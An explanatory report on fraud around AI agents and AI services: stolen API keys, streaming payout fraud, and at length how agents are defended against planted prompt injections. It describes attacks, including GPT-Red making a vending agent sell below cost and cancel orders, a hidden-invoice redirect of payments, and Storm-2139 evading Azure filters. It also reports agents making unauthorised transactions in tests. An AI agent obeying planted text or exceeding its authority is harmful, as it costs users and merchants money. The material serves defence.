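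A shop can easily overlook the cost of refusing honest customers. An accepted fraud usually produces a chargeback, but a refused customer just goes elsewhere, so the software gets no new example to learn from. To measure how often the software wrongly refuses orders, a shop can accept a small random sample of those it would otherwise refuse and count how many end in a dispute. It will lose some goods to fraud this way. Disputes can also mislead the software, because a customer whose agent bought the wrong jacket may report the order as unauthorised, which trains the software to treat agents' orders as fraud.

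### What can merchants do?

As with a shopping agent's spending limit, ordinary code should enforce the limits on a service bot, for example by rejecting any price below cost. It should also set a single cap on the combined total of discount codes, store credits and refunds. Otherwise the bot may replace one kind of giveaway with another, as Seymour Cash did.

A person should approve any claim above the cap, using the order record rather than the bot's account of the conversation. Project Vend shows why a second copy of the same model is a poor substitute for that person. A cap on each claim would not have stopped the fraud ring Forter described, which kept its purchases cheap, so shops also need to limit the total that one account, card or delivery address can claim over several months. This makes fraud slower and more expensive but doesn't end it, because an organised group can spread its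 claims across many accounts, cards and addresses.

Some shops now use AI to check pictures for signs that they were generated. Chinese authorities have also launched detection tools, according to OECD's *AI-Generated Fake Images Used in E-Commerce Refund Fraud in China* (2026). These tools make mistakes, so if false refund claims are rare, most of their flags could be wrong, as with safety classifiers. A watermark is good evidence that AI made a picture, but a picture without one could still be AI-generated.

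Other evidence is harder to fake. A shop can ask for the item back, though this makes little sense for a $10 mug or a box of dead crabs, or it can check the claimant's history. Mastercard, which sells a service for this, lists warning signs such as one card being used for dozens of returns to many different sellers, a pattern no single shop could see. It suggests that merchants hold a suspicious refund for a day or two while they check. The delay is a small burden for most honest customers, and it removes the instant refunds that the fraud ring Forter described depended on.

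Shops can replace some of the signals lost when agents check out by recognising agents that sign their requests. Unit 42 also points to reputation scores based on an agent's past behaviour. A shop could then stop treating fast form-filling by a recognised agent as suspicious, while still blocking unknown programs. In the example where agents place 5% of orders, this would let through nearly all the honest agent orders if those agents were registered.

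An agent's signature would not expose a thief who uses a recognised agent with a stolen card, because it identifies the software but doesn't show whether the user is honest. The company that runs the agent often knows more, such as how old the account is and whether its owner has just added the card. If the company shared such warnings with the shop, they could partly replace the device history that shops use now. For an expensive order, the shop can still ask the bank to verify the cardholder, but this interrupts a customer who used an agent to avoid the checkout.

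## How are AI accounts, cloud billing and creator payouts abused?

Companies that rent out AI models are merchants, and their product is unusually easy to steal. A thief who orders jackets with a stolen card needs a delivery address and a buyer, whereas a thief with a stolen cloud key can use a model within seconds from anywhere and can resell the access. Because the provider charges by use, the bill keeps growing until someone cancels the key.

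The key's owner may also get the blame, since the thief's requests arrive under the owner's name. Microsoft's *Amended Complaint* (2025), a US court filing, quotes the company's customer agreement, which makes customers responsible if their end users' use of the service breaks the agreement. A stolen key can be worth more than the service costs because it lets the thief skip the check on who may become a customer. Microsoft rents out OpenAI's models on Azure, its cloud platform, only to customers who meet its criteria.

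### Storm-2139

In late July 2024, Microsoft discovered that someone was using Azure customers' keys to make images its rules forbid. According to the complaint, thieves had taken keys from several companies, including some in Pennsylvania and New Jersey, and a group Microsoft calls Storm-2139 was using them to sell access to OpenAI's image generator.

Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) divides the group into creators, who wrote the software; providers, who adapted it and sold it at various prices; and users, who made thousands of harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities who had not consented. The group designed the software to get around Azure's safety filters, so customers were buying both stolen computing and a way to avoid those filters.

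Three of the seven users in the complaint apparently made nothing that broke Microsoft's content rules and seem to have wanted only the computing power. Safety classifiers would have had nothing to flag in their requests, so a provider that looks only for forbidden content will miss this kind of theft.

Microsoft reports that members collected credentials customers had exposed publicly, but it acknowledges in the complaint that it doesn't know how they got every key. Developers sometimes publish code with a key accidentally left in it, and thieves use software to search for these keys.

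In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia. According to Akin Gump's *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use*, the court unsealed the case in January 2025 and allowed Microsoft to seize a website that the group depended on. Members began blaming one another in chats that Microsoft was monitoring, and some posted personal details of its lawyers. The lawyers also received tips, including an email claiming that a single service had over 3,500 users and that the group might have stolen millions of dollars' worth of computing. These numbers are weak evidence because Microsoft suspects that several of the emails came from members trying to shift the blame. In the complaint, Microsoft says only that the stolen service was worth more than $5,000, the threshold for such a claim under US computer fraud law.

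In February 2025 Microsoft named four defendants, from Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It withheld the names of two people in Illinois and Florida to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations, and said it was preparing to refer the case to law enforcement.

Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a list of its actions up to June 2026, records that the company seized the group's domains and cut off its income, but mentions no judgment or arrest. The list does report arrests in Nigeria and prison sentences in Egypt for members of two other groups, so there had probably been none in this case. Seizing a website leaves stolen keys working until somebody cancels them.

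### An $82,314 bill in two days

The best-known case of 2026 involved three developers in Mexico who normally spent about $180 a month on Google's cloud services. On 11 and 12 February, someone used their API key to run up $82,314 in charges, mostly for Google's Gemini models, according to Techzine's *Misused Gemini API key results in sky high AI costs for startup*. The developers asked Google for relief, but it had not reduced the bill as of 5 March, according to Tech Newsday's *API key breach triggers $82K Gemini bill for developer team* (2026).

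Many owners of Google keys made them public through ordinary use, although exposing a key is normally careless. A website that shows a Google map contains a key in code that every visitor's browser downloads. Constantinescu (2026) explains in *Leaked Google API keys can unlock Gemini API access and surprise bills* that many teams considered these keys safe to expose because they mostly served to identify a project. When a project turned on Gemini, the same key could also be used for Gemini requests billed to that project. According to heise's *Google's unprotected API keys a security and cost risk*, the security company Truffle Security found that Google gave no warning of the change. The article treats the Mexican startup's bill as an example of the problem.

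Other customers describe similar bills on Google's developer forum. *Unrestricted API key + AI Studio silently enabled Gemini* describes a family tyre shop in Brazil that owed $14,000 after a stranger used its Maps key in June. In *Stuck for 60 days with $19,000 bill due to Gemini privilege escalation*, the key dated from 2018, and Google's billing staff had not settled the case after two months. TechRadar's *'$15K bill destroyed a solo developer’s startup'* reports another such bill. The forum posts show that the problem is real, but they can't establish how often Google refuses to help, because they are the victims' own accounts and customers whose bills Google cancelled have less reason to keep posting.

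Google has since stopped letting customers create keys that work for every service, according to the cloud consultancy DoiT, and it gave owners of existing unrestricted keys until 19 June 2026 to restrict them. The tyre shop's loss came nine days before that deadline. It seems unfair to make the shop pay, because it published its key when doing so was harmless and Google then changed what the key could be used to buy.

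### Fake accounts and hostile traffic

A fraudster can also open a new account instead of stealing one. If a provider gives every new customer free credit, someone with 1,000 false identities can collect it 1,000 times. Someone with a stolen card can use a model heavily before the first bill is due, and a chargeback may then leave the provider unpaid for computing it has already supplied.

Public figures on this abuse of AI services are scarce, but the wider trade in fake accounts is large. Storm-1152, a group in Vietnam, created about 750 million fraudulent Microsoft accounts and sold accounts to other criminals. In 2023 Microsoft and the security company Arkose Labs strengthened their defences. In a list of its actions, Microsoft credits this campaign with cutting fraudulent sign-ups by about 60%. In a more detailed description, Microsoft reports a 60% fall in all sign-up traffic, close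 to the share of sign-ups that Microsoft or its partners later judged abusive. If the detailed description is right, most sign-ups had been fake, and nearly all of the fake ones stopped, at least for a while.

An attacker may also want only to harm the victim. A business with a public chatbot pays for every question, so an attacker can run up its bill with a flood of pointless questions, without stealing a key. As heise points out, strangers with a stolen key can use up the owner's whole Gemini quota, so that the owner's own requests fail. A victim usually can't tell from the bill whether the attacker wanted the output or only wanted to cause damage, and none of the Google cases above establishes that damage was the aim.

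### Alerts, caps and short-lived keys

A billing alert warns the owner when spending passes a set amount. DoiT recommends alerts so that a spike doesn't go unnoticed for days. They are cheap and cause honest users little trouble beyond an occasional false alarm after a busy day. But they can arrive late, because billing data can be delayed. The tyre shop's took ten hours to appear. The Mexican startup's bill grew by an average of about $1,700 an hour, so a ten-hour delay would have added about $17,000 before any alert based on billing data went out.

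With a hard spending cap, the provider would have refused further requests once the startup's monthly bill reached $500. The thief could still use up the cap, and the startup's own product would then stop working until the next month or until someone raised the limit. A surge in real customers would have the same effect. For a company that normally spends $180, a few days of downtime is better than an $82,314 bill. A hospital that relies on a model every hour might choose differently, or set a separate cap for each key so that one theft can't stop everything. Any cap also has to count use as it happens, because one that waits ten hours for billing data would act too late, like the alert.

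Short-lived credentials limit how long a thief can use them. DoiT advises replacing one type of Google credential once it is more than 90 days old. That would help with a key forgotten since 2018, but a thief needed only two days to run up the Mexican startup's bill. If a credential expired after an hour, a thief spending at the same average rate would get about $1,700 of service before having to steal another.

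This creates extra work for the developer, whose software must keep requesting new credentials. Microsoft advises customers to move working products from ordinary keys to its identity service, or at least to replace keys regularly and monitor who has them. Yet according to Microsoft's complaint, keys are the default for most Azure services. Small startups will often keep the default, so a safer default would probably protect more small customers than better advice would.

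### How false plays take other artists' money

In payout fraud, the platform pays the fraudster, whereas cloud fraud leaves somebody with a bill. Music streaming services, for example, pay artists and songwriters according to how often people play their songs, so a fraudster can upload songs and have software play them.

Most services share out a pool of money each month:

payment = pool × the artist's streams ÷ all streams.

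Suppose the pool is $1 million and listeners play 100 million songs. A fraudster then adds 2 million false plays.

| | Honest plays only | With 2 million false plays |
|---|---|---|
| Payment per play | 1 cent | 0.98 cents |
| A band with 1 million plays | $10,000 | $9,804 |
| All other honest artists | $990,000 | $970,588 |
| The fraudster | $0 | $19,608 |

The service pays out $1 million either way, so its accounts show no loss. The band loses $196 with no indication why, and would probably assume that listeners had played a little more music by other artists.

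Generated music makes the uploading part of this fraud nearly free. In April 2025, the French streaming service Deezer was receiving about 20,000 AI-generated tracks a day, according to WIPO, the UN agency for intellectual property. *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) reports that this had risen to nearly 90,000 a day by October 2026, more than half of all new tracks on peak days. AI-generated tracks receive only 1–3% of plays, but Deezer found that up to 85% of those plays were fraudulent in 2025.

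Deezer concludes that people upload such tracks mainly to commit fraud. The figures don't quite establish this, because they measure plays, not uploaders. A few fraudsters could account for most of the false plays while thousands of hobbyists upload songs that nobody hears. Deezer also sells its detection software to other companies, which gives it a reason to stress the problem.

Most streaming fraud does not seem to involve generated music. In 2025, 8% of all plays on Deezer were fraudulent, according to Music In Africa's *Deezer ramps up fight against AI music fraud*. If AI tracks received 3% of plays and 85% of those were fraudulent, that would be about 2.6% of all plays, or roughly a third of the fraud. If they received 1% of plays, their share of the fraud would be about a ninth. A ban on generated music would therefore leave most of the fraudulent plays, even if the fraudsters didn't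 switch to other songs.

### The Michael Smith case

Michael Smith, a musician from North Carolina, collected more than $8 million in royalties between 2017 and 2024. He used up to 10,000 automated accounts at a time to play AI-generated songs, according to Compton (2026) in *Man used AI songs and 10,000 bots to collect $8M*. Lewis Silkin's *AI hits a sour note in US streaming fraud lawsuit* (2024) describes the indictment, in which prosecutors alleged that his partners included the chief executive of an AI music company.

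Smith needed AI only to make the songs. A streaming service would notice millions of sudden plays of an unknown song, so he spread the plays over hundreds of thousands of tracks, The Washington Times (2026) reports. The trade site AI Musicpreneur describes 1,040 accounts that each played about 636 songs a day and together brought in an estimated $1.2 million a year. That is about 660,000 plays a day at roughly half a cent each. Spread over 200,000 songs, it would be three or four plays per song per day.

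A distributor, one of the companies that deliver musicians' songs to streaming services, flagged Michael Smith's streams as abuse in March 2018 and warned that October that it would remove his releases. Smith called the warning "absolutely wrong and crazy", according to Novaknown's *Flagged as Abuse in 2018, Michael Smith's AI-song Bots Kept Getting Paid* (2026). He was still being paid in early 2023, when the Mechanical Licensing Collective, a non-profit body that distributes some US songwriting royalties, halted its payments to him.

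*Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster* (Cooke, 2026) reports that a prosecutor told the court that streaming services did spot suspicious activity and that Smith lied when they asked about it. AI Musicpreneur credits the collective with catching the fraud and says that the services missed it. This understates what the services detected and perhaps also how poorly they followed up.

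Smith pleaded guilty in March 2026 to conspiracy to commit wire fraud and agreed to forfeit $8,091,843.64, as Help Net Security's *Fake AI songs streamed billions of times, netting fraudster $10 million* reports. On 6 October a judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison; prosecutors had wanted nearly four years. Cooke describes the case as the first conviction of a streaming fraudster in the United States, though Denmark had already prosecuted one. The US Department of Justice's *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison* (2026) calls the scheme "super-intelligence assisted", but the fraud began five years before ChatGPT existed.

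As the example of the pool shows, artists together lose everything the fraudster gains, but when thousands share the loss, each loses too little to notice. Smith's lawyers were therefore wrong to argue that he had not really affected any artists or songwriters, though the small individual losses make the argument sound plausible.

### Checking identities and withholding payouts

Streaming services and distributors have introduced identity checks, which make it harder for someone to return under a new name after a ban. Checks on listeners would make it much more expensive to open thousands of automated accounts. Checks on artists would have done less to stop Smith, because his distributor already knew who he was and was exchanging messages with him. Identity checks also burden honest people who lack the right documents, or who publish under another name and don't want a company to hold a copy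 of their passport. AI account providers face much the same trade-off, and could reduce the burden by asking for proof of identity only when a customer wants large amounts of credit.

Deezer removes AI-generated tracks from its recommendations and plans to let users hide them from search by the end of 2026. These measures help listeners who want human musicians but do little to stop fake plays, because a fraudster's software can play a chosen song directly. The measures mainly hurt people who make music with AI and want a real audience.

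Withholding the money targets the fraudster's reason for uploading. When Deezer detects manipulated plays of any kind, it leaves them out of the royalty calculation, so in the example above the band would get its $196 back. But it is hard to be sure that plays are manipulated, because a song that suddenly becomes popular on social media can look much like one that bots have started playing. Some musicians have also bought false plays without understanding what they were paying for, because, as WIPO notes, companies that sell bots present them as a normal way to build an audience.

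A service can limit the harm from mistakes by withholding only the suspicious part of a payment, telling the artist why, and deciding by a fixed date. A month's delay may still leave an independent musician short of rent. But Smith's distributor raised the alarm in 2018, and if the services had withheld the disputed royalties then until someone checked his denials, he could not have kept collecting them for another six years.

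## Which defences work against planted instructions, and how well?

An agent may act on a hostile web page within seconds of reading it, which leaves little time for the kind of manual check a streaming service can make before releasing a suspicious royalty payment. Developers therefore try to stop planted instructions at several points between the page and the agent's action. Google protects the agent in its Chrome browser with fixed rules, which ordinary code applies the same way every time, and with checks by AI models, which are more flexible but can make mistakes. Google says it aims to make attacks difficult and costly, a more modest goal than preventing them.

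### Limiting what the agent reads

Planted text on a page can't influence an agent that never opens that page. CyberInsider reports that, for each task, Chrome keeps one list of sites the agent may only read and another of sites where it may also act. Google Cloud describes this as restricting the agent to sites strictly relevant to the task.

A short list works for paying a gas bill but gets in the way of finding the cheapest waterproof jacket, since the best offer may come from a small shop that isn't on the list. The list also has to come from the user's request, because otherwise instructions on a hostile page could lead the agent to add that page.

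Even a strict allowlist lets through text that strangers post on reputable sites, such as marketplace listings and comments. A shopping agent could avoid this text only by not using marketplaces or reviews.

### Marking outside text as data

After an agent fetches a page, the software can mark the text as untrusted before the model processes it. Microsoft calls its version spotlighting and combines it with developer instructions written to resist manipulation, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*.

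Marking untrusted text adds almost no overhead, so there is little reason not to do it. But a model that has learned to give marked text less weight will still sometimes follow instructions in it, and the mark doesn't show which instructions on a page are legitimate.

### Training the model to resist

Developers can also train the model on attacks until it rarely follows them. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an AI attacker of the same name, built for this purpose. In each training scenario, GPT‑Red controls one piece of outside content, such as an email or part of a web page. It earns a reward if it makes a defending model fail, and the defender earns one for resisting the attack and completing its original task. As the defenders improve, GPT‑Red has to find stronger attacks, and OpenAI then uses those attacks to train the models it sells.

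The defender is also rewarded for completing the original task, because a model that refused everything would resist every attack but be useless. OpenAI tested for a loss of usefulness and found that GPT-5.6 kept its ordinary abilities.

The gains have been large. On OpenAI's automated tests with planted instructions, attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.77% of the time, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. For its successor, the rate was 0.21%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). (A system card is the document in which a developer reports a new model's tests and risks.)

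This defence takes a lot of computing power. OpenAI used as much to train GPT-Red as it did for some of its largest training runs of that type. A shop that rents a model can't do this training itself, but it benefits by choosing a well-trained model.

Training models to resist planted instructions works best against attacks that resemble those in the training data. Because this training targets commands, it may be less effective against planted false facts, as Louck and colleagues' tests of Claude Sonnet 4.6 suggest.

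### Detecting an injection

A detector is a classifier that scans incoming text for signs of an attack, so that the software can remove the text, warn the user or stop the task. Some detectors help much more than others. In late 2025, Anthropic tested its browser agent against an attacker that adapted its methods and had 100 attempts in each test environment. Without safeguards, 8.0% of the attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded. The rate was 7.6% with Anthropic's older safeguards and 1.4% with its improved ones.

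The main drawback of detectors is false alarms. Like the hypothetical safety classifier in the earlier example, a detector might catch 95% of planted instructions and wrongly flag 0.1% of clean pages. About one in 124,000 ordinary web pages contains planted instructions, so if agents read such pages, the detector would raise roughly 124 false alarms for every page that contains them, and more than 99% of its warnings would be wrong.

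That would be intolerable if each warning led to a suspended account. An agent can instead skip the page and try another shop, which barely inconveniences the user. But the honest shop loses a sale and will probably never learn why.

A detector that looks for commands also misses false statements. Attackers who can see its verdicts can keep rewording their text until it passes, as happened with A-VIP's scanner.

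### Planning before reading

A more radical approach is to let the agent decide what to do before it reads anything untrusted. Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) designed such a system, CaMeL, and described it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. Suppose a user asks an agent to find the receipt for a jacket and send the total to the user's accountant. CaMeL would handle the request roughly as follows:

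1. A planning model, which receives only the user's request, writes a short program: find the receipt, extract the total, look up the accountant's address and send the message.
2. A second model reads the receipt and extracts the total. It has no tools, so it can't send anything.
3. Ordinary code runs the program and keeps track of where each piece of data came from.
4. Before each tool call, the code checks a rule, for example that financial details may go only to an address from the user's own contacts.

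Planted text in the receipt could make the second model extract the wrong total. It couldn't add a step to the program or change the recipient, because the planning model never processed that text. This protection doesn't depend on either model detecting the attack.

CaMeL makes agents somewhat less useful. On AgentDojo, a standard set of tasks for testing agents, a system with CaMeL completed 77%, compared with 84% for an unprotected one. Somebody also has to write the rules. Many tasks are hard to plan in advance because the agent's next step depends on what it reads. For example, a user might ask an agent to "follow the instructions in this email", which CaMeL is built to prevent.

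Microsoft's FIDES, which PYMNTS lists among the company's defences, uses a related method. It labels data by how trustworthy and confidential it is, tracks those labels as the agent works, and blocks actions that would break rules based on those labels.

According to Google Cloud, CaMeL partly inspired the User Alignment Critic, a second model in Chrome that checks each action the agent proposes against the user's goal. The critic receives only a description of the action, not the web page, so text on the page can't reach it directly. CyberInsider reports that if the critic rejects an action, the agent has to make a new plan or return control to the user.

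The critic is easier to add to an existing browser than CaMeL, but it gives a weaker guarantee because it relies on a model's judgement. Google Cloud writes that the critic vetoes an attack "instantly", but it can do so only if the action looks wrong. It will let the agent buy a suitable-looking jacket that a false review recommended. CaMeL has the same weakness, because a plan to buy the best-reviewed jacket depends on the reviews.

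### Limiting what the agent can do

Developers can also limit what a successful attack can do. The security company Penligent reports that OpenAI adopted this as its core principle in guidance from March 2026. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI's browser Atlas has a "logged out mode" in which the agent works without the user's accounts. In this mode, an agent that follows planted instructions can't read the user's email or use a card saved at a shop. But the agent also can't check an order or renew a subscription, so users will often turn the mode off for the tasks they most want to delegate.

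Some permissions are easy to overlook, such as loading images. An application that displays a model's reply as a web page may automatically load images from other people's servers, which can leak private data. Google Cloud advises developers to block such images or ask the user first, and to remove dangerous code from the reply before displaying it. These fixes take little effort and don't depend on the model.

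Limits help only if someone sets them sensibly. OpenAI let GPT-Red attack an AI agent, built by Andon Labs, that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth more than $100 to sell at the same price, and cancel another customer's order. The attack stayed within the machine's minimum price, but a $0.50 minimum is useless for goods that cost $100, and one customer's messages should never have been able to cancel another's order.

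### Asking the user

Chrome asks for the user's approval before its agent makes a purchase or opens a banking or medical site, according to AiNews' *Google Explains How Chrome Secures Agentic AI Features*. Atlas has a "Watch Mode" meant to keep users attentive while its agent works on sensitive sites.

OpenAI tested its models on workplace tasks with ambiguous instructions and many chances to make mistakes, with and without a policy telling the model when to ask for approval. The policy cut unauthorised transactions by GPT-5.6 Sol from 38.0% to 7.4%. For the more careful GPT-6 Astra, it cut them from 6.8% to 4.3% but didn't reduce data leaks. The agents in these tests overstepped without being attacked, so the results don't show how well the policy would stop planted instructions. The policy is also part of the model's instructions, so an agent deceived by planted text might not ask for approval.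 An approval step in ordinary code, like the one AP2 requires, avoids that weakness.

The harder problem is that users may stop reading the agent's approval requests. Suppose one request in 1,000 results from an attack. A user who has approved hundreds without regret has good reason to expect that the next one is safe too. More requests could therefore make each one less effective. They also remove much of the benefit of an agent, because a user who must watch every click saves little effort.

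Agents should ask for the user's approval rarely, and only for actions the user can judge in a few seconds, such as a first payment to an unfamiliar company or sending a document to a new address. The approval screen should show the payee, amount and item taken directly from the transaction, because the agent's summary may repeat the attacker's false claims.

### Checking during and after the task

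OpenAI also runs a monitoring system whenever GPT-6 Astra uses tools for outside customers, which it says uses significant compute. For the company's always-on agents, called dots, a separate reviewer model can also block certain commands before they run. The reviewer did slightly less well when it was unclear whether the user had authorised the action, which is a problem for shopping because people often give vague instructions.

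Monitoring that detects an attack only after it happens can't recover a stablecoin payment or a leaked password, but it can protect the next user. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a similar effort in which an automated attacker searches for working attacks so that OpenAI can fix the weaknesses before criminals find them. Both methods require the company to read or simulate much of what agents do, and monitoring reduces users' privacy.

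### Do three good layers make one excellent one?

Companies combine these defences in the hope that one will stop what another misses. Suppose three layers each miss 10% of attacks. If their failures are independent, the share that gets past all three is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

But failures often have a common cause. Suppose 5% of attacks are so well disguised that every layer misses them. Each layer can still have an overall miss rate of 10% if it misses about 5.3% of the remaining attacks. The share that gets through is then

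0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ ≈ 5%.

That is 50 times as many attacks, even though each layer performs just as well when tested alone. In the worst case, all three layers miss the same 10% of attacks, so the second and third stop nothing that the first misses.

Two language models trained on similar attacks are likely to share weaknesses, as Claudius and its AI manager did in Anthropic's shop. A detector and a hard spending limit share far fewer, because text that gets past the detector has no effect on the limit. A company should therefore test its defences together, and should prefer adding a different kind of defence to adding another of the same kind.

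### The newest resistance figures

The figures below come from OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra, published in September 2026, and from The Decoder's report on Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5, published in July. Both companies have since released newer models. Gray Swan, a security company that tests AI systems by attacking them, supplied two of the tests.

| Model | Setting | What counts as a success | Rate |
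|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser agent, 129 scenarios | An attack on the agent works | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark | At least one of 15 attempts works | 2.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan benchmark: coding, tools and computer use | At least one of 15 attempts works | 8.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's automated tests | A single attempt works | 0.21% |
| Dots, running on GPT-6 Astra | 16,600 hostile emails in 100 simulated inboxes | An email causes an unauthorised action | 0% |

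GPT-6 Astra's two rates differ by a factor of 40. One test counted single attempts and the other allowed the attacker 15, but that explains only part of the gap. If each attempt had a 0.21% chance of success, at least one of 15 independent attempts would succeed about 3% of the time. The attacks and tasks also differed.

The setting can matter even more. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, never succeeded in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its screen without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and 78.6% of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt. With safeguards, 57.1% had still succeeded by then.

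Tests also change from one card to the next. On coding tasks, an attacker that adapted its methods succeeded in 7.03% of single attempts against Claude Opus 4.8, or 2.09% with safeguards, according to VentureBeat. The attack success rate on coding for the older Opus 4.6 was 0%. The increase is probably due to better attacks rather than a weaker model.

Anthropic's Opus 5 may well be the more resistant model, but the Gray Swan rows don't establish that, because results with the same benchmark's name can come from different attacks and safeguards. OpenAI used 1,810 selected attacks from the first four months of 2026 and switched its safeguards on. A fair comparison would need one tester to run both models on the same attacks under the same conditions. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports on an older Gray Swan benchmark that does compare companies.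 Attack rates reached 92% for models such as Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.1. All of the models in that comparison are now out of date, so the ranking may be too.

A result of 0% also has a margin of error. For 0 successes in 129 scenarios, the 95% confidence interval runs up to 2.8%. The 16,600 hostile emails arrived in 100 batches from the same automated attacker, so they are not independent tests. If each inbox counts as one test, the interval runs up to 3.6% of inboxes. People who attacked dots by hand did find weaknesses, mostly in how the agents handled sensitive information and asked for approval. OpenAI changed its confirmation policy in response. It acknowledges that some vulnerabilities remain, but says that exploiting them typically takes a lot of preparation and that they are often hard to reproduce.

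### What a 1% success rate means

Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success and an attacker makes 100 independent attempts. The chance that all of them fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

Treating attempts as independent exaggerates the danger of repeating similar attacks. Gray Swan's attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. If the attempts had been independent, the last two figures would have been 38% and 99%. Some of the test scenarios were probably easy to attack, while others resisted almost everything, so further attempts at the hard ones mostly failed.

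Testing can also understate the danger, because a serious attacker learns from each failure. When OpenAI set GPT-Red and human testers the same challenge against GPT-5.1, the humans found a working attack in 13% of scenarios and GPT-Red in 84%. Human testing alone would have made the model look far safer than it was. A fixed list of old attacks measures resistance only to those attacks, and an attacker who adapts to the defence will generally do better. The Gray Swan result for GPT-6 Astra may therefore overstate the model's resistance, since the attacks used were at least four months old when it came out.

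An average rate also understates the risk, because an attacker who finds the one wording in 100 that works will keep using it. If many people's agents run on the same model, a page tuned to deceive one of them may deceive a large share of the rest.

### Tests by outsiders

Outside researchers have less reason than developers to choose flattering tests, and their results from 2026 are mixed. Models rarely obeyed the mostly crude instructions that Khodayari et al. took from real web pages. But Zscaler and Louck et al. both found that many models did worse when the planted instructions fitted the purchase.

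Claude Opus 5 was an exception, as it almost never accepted the false product claim that Louck and colleagues tested. This result agrees with Anthropic's own figures on a different kind of attack and suggests that the model's caution extends beyond planted commands. But it covers only one model in one shopping system, and the study did not include GPT-6 Astra. Gray Swan's tests are external but not fully independent, because it runs them in collaboration with the companies whose models it tests.

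### Can the problem be solved?

OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", according to Fortune (2025). The browser company Brave warned in research published around the same time that all AI-powered browsers are vulnerable. AP2's designers and David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre also doubt that the problem can be fully solved. On this view, developers should expect the model to fail and should limit the damage when it does.

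The main argument for this view is that training makes a model less likely to obey planted text but doesn't give it a firm boundary between data and instructions. GPT-Red's record supports this. By the end of its training, it could break nearly every model OpenAI tried it on, up to and including GPT-5.5, even though several of them had been trained using earlier attackers. GPT-5.6 then resisted GPT-Red, but a stronger attacker may still break it.

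There is substantial evidence for optimism, most of it from 2026. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of Anthropic's tests, reports that browser attacks succeeded 80.41% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6 but only 0.68% of the time, or once in 148 tests, against the later Claude Mythos Preview. Both figures are for the models without safeguards, so filters can't explain the improvement. Anthropic then reported further gains for Opus 5 in coding, computer use and browsing. Designs such as CaMeL add guarantees that don't depend on training. No one has solved phishing either, but people still bank online because banks and customers have kept the losses tolerable.

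The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Few optimists claim that the attack success rate will reach exactly zero, and OpenAI expected to keep reducing the risk even though it wrote that nobody would fully remove it. In practice, they dispute how much an agent should be allowed to do now, which depends as much on the size of the possible loss as on the success rate. At a success rate of 0.21% per attempt, an attacker targeting an agent that can spend $200 gains an average of at most 42 cents per attempt. If the agent has access to $50,000, the average gain is up to $105.

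Even 42 cents per attempt may be worth an attacker's trouble, because planting text costs almost nothing and one page can reach many agents. A million attempts would bring in up to $420,000. So the low rates justify letting agents make small purchases within firm limits, particularly where payments can be reversed, but they don't yet justify giving an agent free use of a bank account. The case for that would be much stronger if the rates stayed near zero for a year or two against well-funded attackers with unlimited attempts.

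## Who bears the loss when an AI agent pays a fraudster?

Even a well-defended agent will sometimes pay the wrong account. RUSI, a British security think tank, set out a hypothetical case in December 2026. A very small firm lets an AI agent settle routine invoices below £1,000. A fraudster emails the firm an invoice with hidden instructions to use new bank details, and the agent sends the money to that account. The owner has not clicked on anything malicious or approved the payment.

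If the invoice was for £950, the firm probably still owes its real supplier that amount, so without a refund it pays twice. British law offers two routes to a refund, and lawmakers wrote both with a human payer in mind.

### Did the firm authorise the payment?

Under the Payment Services Regulations 2017, a bank must promptly refund an unauthorised payment, and a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it. But a payer can consent in advance, without approving each payment. The firm set up its agent to pay invoices, so the bank can argue that the firm authorised this payment too.

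The firm's best reply is that the payment fell outside what it agreed to. RUSI distinguishes permission to pay existing suppliers at verified bank details from a wider discretion to choose who gets paid. The firm has a good argument if it gave only the narrow permission and the agent paid a stranger's account, but a much weaker one if it told the agent to "pay the invoices". The rules don't settle which kind of consent a customer gives by setting up an agent.

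The firm also needs evidence that it didn't authorise the payment, because the instruction reached the bank through the firm's own account access and looked like any other. Under the regulations, a record that somebody used the customer's credentials doesn't necessarily prove that the customer authorised the payment, which helps the firm a little. A signed mandate like those AP2 uses would show the limits the firm had set, but an ordinary bank transfer doesn't carry one.

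### Can anyone deceive a customer who never saw the invoice?

The other route is for authorised push payment fraud, in which a fraudster deceives the payer into sending the money. Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse most victims, including firms as small as this one. The sending and receiving banks split the cost equally, up to £85,000, as the law firm Freshfields (2026) explains.

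The definition requires the fraudster to "manipulate, deceive or persuade a consumer", where "consumer" includes the smallest businesses. Here the fraudster manipulated software, and RUSI points out that the rules don't cover this possibility. The payment may therefore qualify under neither route, because one excludes authorised payments and the other requires that a person was deceived.

| How the bank classes the £950 payment | Firm loses | Firm's bank loses | Receiving bank loses |
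|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised | £0, or at most £35 | The rest | £0 |
| Authorised, and the fraud rules apply | £0 to £100 | £425 to £475 | £425 to £475 |
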